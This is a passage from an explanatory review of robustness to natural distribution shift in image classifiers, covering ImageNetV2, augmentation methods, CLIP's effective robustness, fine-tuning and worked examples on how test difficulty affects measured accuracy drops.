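$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)$$

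A useful method should make both quantities positive.

### What 204 models gained on ImageNetV2

The researchers tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard ones, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on substantially more data. Many of the 86 used adversarial training or data augmentation. In adversarial training, the network learns from images with tiny pixel changes, computed to mislead it as much as possible. In data augmentation, it learns from altered copies of the training images. AugMix combines simple alterations at random, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and DeepAugment passes images through a deliberately damaged image-processing network.

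These are some of the results:

| Network and training | Original accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.13 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.42 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with larger pixel changes | 47.91 | 1.35 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.60 | −1.10 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.54 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.66 | 0.73 |
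| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.18 | 2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 82.69 | 1.59 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million Google images | 88.32 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-101, the same 300 million images | 79.20 | −0.23 |
| BiT ResNet-101, a larger part of ImageNet | 84.78 | −1.35 |

The stronger form of adversarial training shows why relative robustness matters. It puts the network 1.35 points above the trend, but it also lowers accuracy on the original test set by 28 points and leaves the network far less accurate on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary ResNet-50.

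Differences in effective robustness of a point or less mean little here. The full results include five ordinary ResNet-50 networks with original accuracies between 75.5% and 76.2%. None was trained to be more robust, yet their effective robustness ranges from −0.77 to 0.31. DeepAugment alone is slightly above that range, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix is inside it.

The gains from Instagram images look more reliable because all four networks trained on them, which differ in size, are between 1.26 and 1.59 points above the trend. But more data is not enough to put a network above the trend. All five BiT networks, which were trained on more of ImageNet than the usual 1,000 classes, are below it, and so is one of the two networks in the table trained on Google's 300 million images.

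To isolate the effect of quantity, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of the standard training set, from a half down to one thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but they found no change in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The same happened when they reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125. As on CIFAR-10.2, more images of the same sort only moved networks along the line, which is consistent with both harder examples and poor extrapolation.

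The researchers also checked whether robustness to artificially altered images carries over to ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and average effective robustness to altered images was only 0.24 for 38 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, and −0.05 for adversarial pixel changes. Some individual corruptions had higher correlations, up to 0.56 for changes in brightness. But this link doesn't seem to be causal, since a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28, close to the −0.36 of a comparable standard network.

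Taori and colleagues conclude that most existing methods help little or not at all when the test set changes naturally. Only training on larger and more varied data helps, and its benefits are small and inconsistent. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from the expected 8.6 points to 7.5. They infer that closing the gap will probably require both new algorithms and a better understanding of training data.

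That conclusion assumes that a robust network could avoid the whole 8.6-point drop, because people's accuracy barely falls. But Engstrom and colleagues attribute about 70% of the average drop to a harder mix of images. If the same share applies to this network, better extrapolation could recover only about 2.6 points. This is a rough estimate, because their figure is an average over many other networks. A gain of 1.1 points would then be about two-fifths of the recoverable drop rather than an eighth of the whole, provided that the gain came from better extrapolation.

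### Where augmentation does help

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used other test sets and reached a more favourable view of augmentation. The most important is ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, origami figures, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's makers told their workers to accept only photographs, so for most classes a network has seen few such images in training, which makes ImageNet-R among the test sets most likely to require extrapolation.

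An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the original images in these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Training with both DeepAugment and AugMix cut its error on renditions to 53.2%, while its error on the original images barely changed, at 8.0%. This gain of more than 10 points can't come from better general accuracy, and the same method gained nothing on ImageNetV2. Training on ten times as much labelled data, taken from the rest of ImageNet, only cut the error on renditions to 62.8%.

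Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that had helped against artificial blur and the other standard corruptions helped on these too. They cite an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper for the claim that robustness methods do not help with natural changes in the data, and present both results as evidence against it.

Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R to their own tests. They confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix has substantial effective robustness there, at 11.2 points. Some networks trained on extra data did better, reaching up to 29.1 points, but that data may have contained renditions. A cartoon lighthouse doesn't test extrapolation if the network was trained on thousands of cartoon lighthouses. Both groups point out this problem for the Instagram networks.

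The two sets of results are consistent because training with DeepAugment and AugMix helps on renditions but not measurably on re-collected photographs. Two networks trained this way have effective robustness of −0.08 and 0.25 on ImageNetV2. DeepAugment distorts textures and fine detail, which is roughly what changes between a photograph and an embroidery. That it doesn't help on ImageNetV2 suggests the new photographs don't differ from the old ones mainly in texture or image quality.

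Augmentation also fails on some changes that are clearly changes in kind, so its failure on ImageNetV2 doesn't rule out a difference in kind between the old and new photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise types of business from pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Its error rate was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France, where buildings and shop signs look different. With AugMix, the error rates were 26.6% and 55.4%. Other augmentations did no better in France, presumably because no distortion of an American shopfront turns it into a French one. If the new photographs in ImageNetV2 contained unfamiliar poses or settings, augmentation might fail on them for the same reason.

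Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method they tested helped everywhere, and they recommend testing on several kinds of change at once. That advice fits the evidence better than a general verdict for or against robustness methods. Each method repairs only certain kinds of failure, so one can't infer the cause of a drop from the fact that a few methods didn't fix it.

### A gain without better extrapolation

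A method that succeeds on ImageNetV2 doesn't identify the cause either. Take the invented test sets in which the share of hard images rises from 28% to 52%, and a standard model with 90% on easy images and 40% on hard ones falls from 76% to 64%. Now take a second model that gets 86.1% of easy images and 50% of hard ones right. On the old set it scores

$$0.72 \times 86.1\% + 0.28 \times 50\% = 76.0\%$$

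and on the new set

$$0.48 \times 86.1\% + 0.52 \times 50\% = 67.3\%$$

If other standard models with 76% accuracy on the original test set also score 64% on the new one, the second model has an effective robustness of 3.3 points. It gains this advantage because it is slightly worse on easy images but much better on hard ones, and the new set has more hard images. Extrapolation isn't involved, since both models are exactly as accurate on new images as on old ones of the same difficulty.

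The gap in accuracy between easy and hard images is 50 points for the first model and 36.1 for the second, so the same increase in the share of hard images lowers their accuracy by 12 and 8.7 points respectively. Anything that narrows this gap will therefore make a model seem more robust on a harder test set.

The prediction that pre-training should produce effective robustness only if poor extrapolation causes much of the drop assumes that pre-training does not change a model's relative accuracy on easy and hard images. If a large and varied dataset also contains many hard images, pre-training on it could well narrow the gap between the two, and the resulting gain would not be evidence about extrapolation. Gains of 1 or 2 points, like those of the Instagram networks, are small enough to arise in this way.

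### Models that learned from captioned web images

CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, produced the largest gain on ImageNetV2 in these comparisons. It can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification. CLIP is given a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a mud turtle", and picks the text whose internal representation is most similar to the image's.

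In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues (2021) compared zero-shot CLIP with standard ImageNet models on seven test sets with natural distribution shifts. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on the original and new test sets by up to 75%. The improvement was smaller but still clear on ImageNetV2, where CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on the original test set, so it should have scored about 70% on ImageNetV2, compared with about 64% for a standard model with the same original accuracy.

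Test images in CLIP's training data are unlikely to explain this. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for overlap and found that it raised overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and usually by less than 0.1. Their search could have missed some copies, but it would have had to miss a great many for overlap to be the explanation.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard models on all the natural changes it examined. They also had higher accuracy on the new images in every case except ImageNetV2. The paper suggests that standard models work well on ImageNetV2 because it is so similar to ImageNet. On that test set, CLIP's smaller drop therefore gave it no accuracy advantage over a standard model that started higher.

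#### Captions or images

CLIP differs from earlier models in several ways, including the amount of data, the kind of images, the use of language and the training objective. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. For one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images so that they could train one network on the images and their text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with the usual class labels.

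The network trained on texts roughly followed the same trend as standard ImageNet models, so language on its own brought no clear gain in robustness. The best version scored only 31.5% on the original test set and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, far below CLIP, so comparing the two assumes that the trend holds across a wide range of accuracies. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also classifies models trained on these captions as non-robust.

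In the other main experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network without showing it any sentences. They used 15 million captioned images from YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photographs. They trained the network first on the images alone, then on class labels made by searching the captions for class names. For example, the caption "across the ruins of Muchelney church" would give the label "church". The network performed about as well as one trained with CLIP's method on the same data.

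The researchers conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more varied. Captions help only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes. This fits the earlier finding that training on random subsets of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged. Robustness apparently depends much more on which images a model learns from than on how many.

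#### More even, or less tied to ImageNet

If a lack of varied training images caused the accuracy drop, that would favour the extrapolation explanation. Removing the drop by training on varied web images would not be enough to show this, because web images could help in at least two other ways.

Training on captioned images could make a model's accuracy more even across typical and unusual photographs. The images that Shirali and Hardt selected by caption varied more within each class than ImageNet's, so a model trained on captioned images has presumably seen more objects at odd angles or in odd places. It may then be more accurate on such photographs in both test sets and, like the second model in the invented example, lose less accuracy when their share rises. Mayo and colleagues' finding that CLIP does well on images that people need longer to recognise supports this explanation.

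CLIP's smaller drop probably comes at least partly from being less affected by harder images. By Engstrom and colleagues' best estimate, the harder mix of images alone lowers standard models' accuracy by about 8 points, but CLIP lost only 6 points in total. Even if CLIP extrapolated perfectly, it would still have to be less affected by the harder mix than standard models are. However, their most cautious estimate of the mix's effect is 6.0 points, in which case better extrapolation alone could explain CLIP's smaller drop. The comparison is also rough, because their figures are averages over networks with a range of accuracies.

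The other possibility is that models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on the original test set because they have learned its labellers' habits. They may lose part of this advantage on ImageNetV2, while zero-shot CLIP never had it. CLIP's smaller drop would then come from a lower score on the original images, not from any special ability on the new ones.

The two-part split counts the loss of a home advantage as poor extrapolation, and by the same best estimate, poor extrapolation accounts for only 3.6 points in total. A home advantage could therefore explain a good share of the 6 points by which CLIP beats the trend, but hardly all of them.

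There is also direct evidence that CLIP is not especially good at extrapolating. It reads digitally rendered text well but recognises only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Radford and colleagues found that a simple statistical classifier working on raw pixels does better, and that CLIP's training data contains almost no images like these digits. This suggests that CLIP is robust mainly on images like those it was trained on.

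### What happens when the model is fitted to ImageNet

An experiment with CLIP tests whether training on ImageNet gives a model a home advantage on the original test set. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's internal features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on them, using ImageNet's training images and labels. Accuracy on the original test set rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy across the seven other test sets fell slightly.

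| Test set | Change in accuracy after fitting to ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | clear increase |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | −1.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

The changes on the two remaining sets, both taken from videos, were too small to matter.

ImageNetV2 was the only one of the seven test sets on which CLIP's accuracy clearly rose after it learned from ImageNet's training images. That training helped on photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure, and either did not help or hurt on the other six. This is some of the better evidence that ImageNetV2's images are similar in kind to ImageNet's. If most of them had been unlike ImageNet's, the change in accuracy would probably have been closer to the change on ObjectNet.

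But the benefit carried over only partly to other test sets. After the fitting, CLIP's effective robustness was similar to that of the best earlier ImageNet models. If this also holds for ImageNetV2 alone, the fitted model should score 76% to 78% there, a gain of roughly 6 to 8 points. A standard model that improved from 76.2% to 85.4% on the original test set would gain 10 to 12 points on ImageNetV2. So some of what CLIP learned from the fitting seems to have helped only on the original test set, as we would expect if training on ImageNet gives models an advantage on its own test set. Or fitting may have helped most with typical, easy images, which are more common in the original set.

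Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to between 1 and 128 ImageNet images per class, doubling the number each time, and its effective robustness fell gradually as the number grew. With 16 images per class, the fitted model was about as accurate on ImageNet as zero-shot CLIP but less robust.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked effective robustness during fine-tuning, when a pre-trained model continues to train on a new dataset. Models pre-trained on larger datasets showed effective robustness midway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end. Most of Taori and colleagues' networks with extra data had been fine-tuned on ImageNet before testing, which may be why many of them were so close to the line.

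Andreassen and colleagues also found that effective robustness was higher when the dataset was larger or more varied, or contained more difficult examples. The effect of difficult examples would be expected if robust models are partly those that do relatively well on hard images. The robust models also correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong. The other models therefore share some errors that different training can remove, but they could make those errors because the examples are unfamiliar or because they are hard in a familiar way.

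Later work is less pessimistic about fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* finds that the robustness of CLIP models decreases when they are fine-tuned on ImageNet but remains significant. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, keep more of it with a simple trick. They take the adjustable numbers, or weights, of the zero-shot model and of its fine-tuned copy and average them:

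$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between can combine much of the fine-tuned model's accuracy with much of the original's robustness. A model can therefore learn patterns specific to ImageNet without losing everything it had learned about other images.

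The fine-tuning method also matters. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven strategies on six training domains. Training only a final classifier on fixed features, as Radford and colleagues did, gave the lowest average robustness on other domains (61%), while adjusting the whole network gave the highest (73%). The other strategies were close to one another. The steep loss that Radford and colleagues measured may therefore be partly due to their method, not just to ImageNet's images.

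### The choice of the original test set

The idea of a home advantage also exposes a weakness in effective robustness. The formula uses accuracy on the original ImageNet test set as a measure of general skill, which is fair when all the models learned from ImageNet but less fair when one of them learned from something else.

Suppose a model trained on ImageNet scores 76% on ImageNet's test set and 64% on ImageNetV2, while a model trained on web images scores 70% and 64%. The straight-line fit predicts about 57.5% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 70% on the original test set, so the web model has an effective robustness of 6.5 points. If a test set of web images replaced the original one, the web model might score 76% on it and the ImageNet model 70%. The two models would still tie on ImageNetV2, but the ImageNet model would now have the higher accuracy relative to its baseline score, so each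 model looks more robust when the baseline test set resembles the other model's training data.

Shi and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* by using images from YFCC as a second reference point alongside ImageNet, so that both kinds of training data have their own test set. *Interpreting CLIP* refers to this approach but limits its own analysis to changes measured from ImageNet, where it treats CLIP's advantage as beyond doubt. That choice is reasonable for studying how CLIP works, but it leaves open how much of the advantage would remain if changes were measured from a more neutral starting point.

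Web-trained models are weaker evidence about the cause of the drop on ImageNetV2 than they first appear. Their accuracy falls less than that of standard models, which shows that part of the drop depends on the training data rather than on the new photographs alone. But this difference could arise either because standard models fail on unfamiliar photographs or because they do unusually well on the original test set.

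### Test sets that can't reward a method

Special training methods have also disappointed on benchmarks other than ImageNetV2. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) examined algorithms designed to learn from several sources of data and predict well on a new one. They built a common test bench with seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched the best of these algorithms. Taori and colleagues note the similarity to their own results.

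The algorithms may not work, or the test sets may lack the kind of change they are designed to handle. Many of these algorithms try to stop a model from relying on cues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data, such as a green background for cows. Whether this helps depends on how much the cue changes between the training and test data.

Suppose a model that relies entirely on background is right on 90% of the original images, and a model that ignores background is right on 85% of any test set. If the background still fits the label in 88% of the new images, the first model still scores higher, even though the second has learned the more reliable rule. The first model would fall behind only if the background became less informative still, fitting the label in, say, 50% of the images.

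In that last case, models that rely more on the cue do better on the old set and worse on the new one, so accuracy on the new set can't also rise closely with accuracy on the old. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They consider a test set unsuitable for showing whether a model has stopped relying on unstable cues if new accuracy rises closely with old accuracy, and most popular test sets in this field have that pattern.

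ImageNetV2 is an extreme case because the trend among standard models explains practically all of the variation in accuracy. It can still be used to compare ordinary models, but it is a poor test of whether methods that remove misleading cues help. Their failure on ImageNetV2 is little evidence of how they would perform on CIFAR-10-Neg or Camelyon17, where the linear trend does not hold.

This criticism doesn't depend on the harder-examples explanation. Even if standard models fail to extrapolate to some of the new photographs, they evidently all fail to a similar extent, so a method could fix some other, larger weakness and show no gain on the new test set.

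### Accuracy at matched difficulty

A fairer test would compare a model's accuracy on old and new images that are equally hard. This would help distinguish two hypothetical cases in which a training method shrinks the accuracy drop. In the first, the new test set has more hard images, and the method brings the model's accuracy on hard images closer to its accuracy on easy ones. In the second, the mix is the same but models do worse on both easy and hard new images, and the method reduces that loss.

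| Case | Model | Easy images, old → new (%) | Hard images, old → new (%) | Overall, old → new (%) | New accuracy with the old mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hard images | Standard | 90 → 90 | 40 → 40 | 76 → 64 | 76 |
| More hard images | With the method | 86.1 → 86.1 | 50 → 50 | 76 → 67.3 | 76 |
| Same mix, poor extrapolation | Standard | 90 → 78 | 40 → 28 | 76 → 64 | 64 |
| Same mix, poor extrapolation | With the method | 90 → 81.3 | 40 → 31.3 | 76 → 67.3 | 67.3 |

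The overall accuracies are identical in the two cases, and the method has an effective robustness of 3.3 points in both. In the last column, which uses the old mix of difficulty, the method gains nothing in the first case and 3.3 points in the second, where it improves extrapolation.

For real models, the last column is the selection-adjusted accuracy, which researchers could compute from Engstrom and colleagues' existing ratings without collecting new photographs. A study of a robustness method would report this figure and the original accuracy for the same network with and without the method. It would also report accuracy on old and new images at each level of agreement, because a single average can hide a gain on hard images that comes with a loss on easy ones.

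Such a study would need to account for chance more carefully than usual, because the effect could be small. If selection frequency explains all but 3.6 points of the drop, a method that completely fixed extrapolation could raise accuracy by only about 3.6 points at matched difficulty. Sampling error is manageable, since two networks that differ in whether they are correct on 10% of the 10,000 images have a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points on the difference between their accuracies. Variation among ordinary ResNet-50 networks is a bigger problem, because their accuracies differ by up to a point for no known reason. Researchers would have to train each network several times, with and without the method, before a 1-point gain was good evidence that the method helped.

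Matching test sets by worker agreement also leaves some differences in difficulty, for example when photographs show several objects. A method that helped with crowded scenes could again appear to improve extrapolation. Counting every valid label as correct would remove part of this problem. Testing the same method on plainly new kinds of images, such as the renditions in ImageNet-R, helps with the rest, because a gain there is much harder to explain by a change in the mix of easy and hard images.
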